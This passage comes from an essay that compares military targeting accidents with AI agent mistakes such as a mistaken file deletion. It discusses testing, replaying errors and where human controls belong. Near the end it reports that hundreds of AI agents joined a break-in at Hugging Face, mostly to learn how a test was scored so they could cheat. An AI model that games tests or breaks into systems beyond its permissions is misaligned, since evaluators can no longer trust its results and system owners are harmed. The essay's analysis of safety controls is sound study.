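Researchers can also replay an agent's mistake. They can restore a copy of the files, change one word of the instruction and count how often the result changes. The Air Force could not send the same two pilots towards the same helicopters a hundred times, changing only the IFF code. Replaying a mistake shows directly whether fixing a particular cause would have prevented it, which accident reports usually leave open. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* did something similar by rewriting instructions to state what counted as success, and the agents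 then succeeded more consistently over repeated runs.

An agent can be tested the same way before anyone relies on it. Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests to check that targeting software does not recommend strikes where protected emblems, such as the red cross, are present. Small Wars Journal calls for testers to have the authority to block a system. Patriot's history supports giving them that authority, because test results alone did not get its faults fully fixed. An office could likewise give an agent ten ambiguous deletion instructions in a copy of the office's data, and withhold access to the real data if the agent guesses.

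Confirming a target is also easier for an AI agent. The agent can list the files that a command would delete without deleting any of them, while a pilot can do nothing comparable with a bomb.

### Where to put the controls

CNA drew its lessons for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Many participants wanted a person to approve each attack, but CNA argued that people had made the final decision in many of the mistaken attacks and that control should cover the whole process. Its example is the Navy jet that a Patriot shot down. People had several chances to prevent the shootdown. Long before the launch, planners chose where to put the batteries and did not set up corridors for returning aircraft. The crew of the radar aircraft did not work towards a common picture with the batteries.

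CNA also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Drones had sharp cameras and precise weapons, yet their rate of incidents that harmed civilians was ten times as high. CNA blamed a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, though it limited the finding to that time and setting. An agent that reads files accurately could cause harm for similar reasons if the people who know what a folder contains aren't the ones giving the instructions.

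CNA's argument about weapons also fits the deletion at PocketOS well. Asking someone to approve the delete command would have been one control. The company could also have kept the access token away from the agent, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. These other controls matter more when a person has to approve hundreds of commands a day. Brookings quotes the psychologist John Hawley as saying that people are "very poor" at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed.

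Crootof blames institutions more than software. She argues that the Pentagon's way of choosing targets was already flawed, that AI's speed and scale can multiply old errors, and that having a person approve the output would not fix the underlying process. Crootof also wants governments to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war. The law offers them little when nobody acted wilfully, and having to pay would give institutions a reason to prevent further accidents.

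The false entry at Minab supports this view because it was older than the software, whatever part Maven played later. Responsibility is harder to divide in the Patriot cases, because the software misclassified aircraft and the Army left the fault in place. The argument needs some adjustment for a person using an agent at home, who has no targeting staff to reform. The institutions are then the companies that build the agent and store the data, since they decide what the agent can delete by default and how long the user can recover deleted data.

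### Which catastrophic risks the evidence bears on

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on preventing harm to humanity as a whole. It distinguishes mistakes, in which the AI does not know that its action will cause harm, from misalignment, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

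They expect mistakes to cause such severe harm much less often than misalignment or deliberate misuse. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work, as it has for human mistakes. They suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking actions automatically before they take effect, and introducing systems in stages.

The military evidence concerns mistakes, and it is most relevant when an agent acts on the wrong object, nobody can undo the action, or many copies repeat it. It gives some reason to be less confident than Shah and colleagues. The Army and the Pentagon had testing and review procedures, but false classifications and records still got through. Human mistakes tend to happen one at a time, whereas a thousand agents controlling parts of a grid could all rely on the same outdated maintenance list. Still,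 even the worst of these attacks was far smaller than the disasters Shah and colleagues have in mind, so the record cannot show how likely such a disaster is.

The military record is little help with AI agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, because a clearer description of the target offers little protection against an agent that understands its instructions and does something else. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026) report that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to learn how a test was scored so that they could cheat.

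METR, which evaluates AI systems, has also urged AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers in charge, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations would resemble boards of inquiry, but METR wants them to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. After a mistaken deletion, investigators would first ask which folder the agent thought it was deleting.
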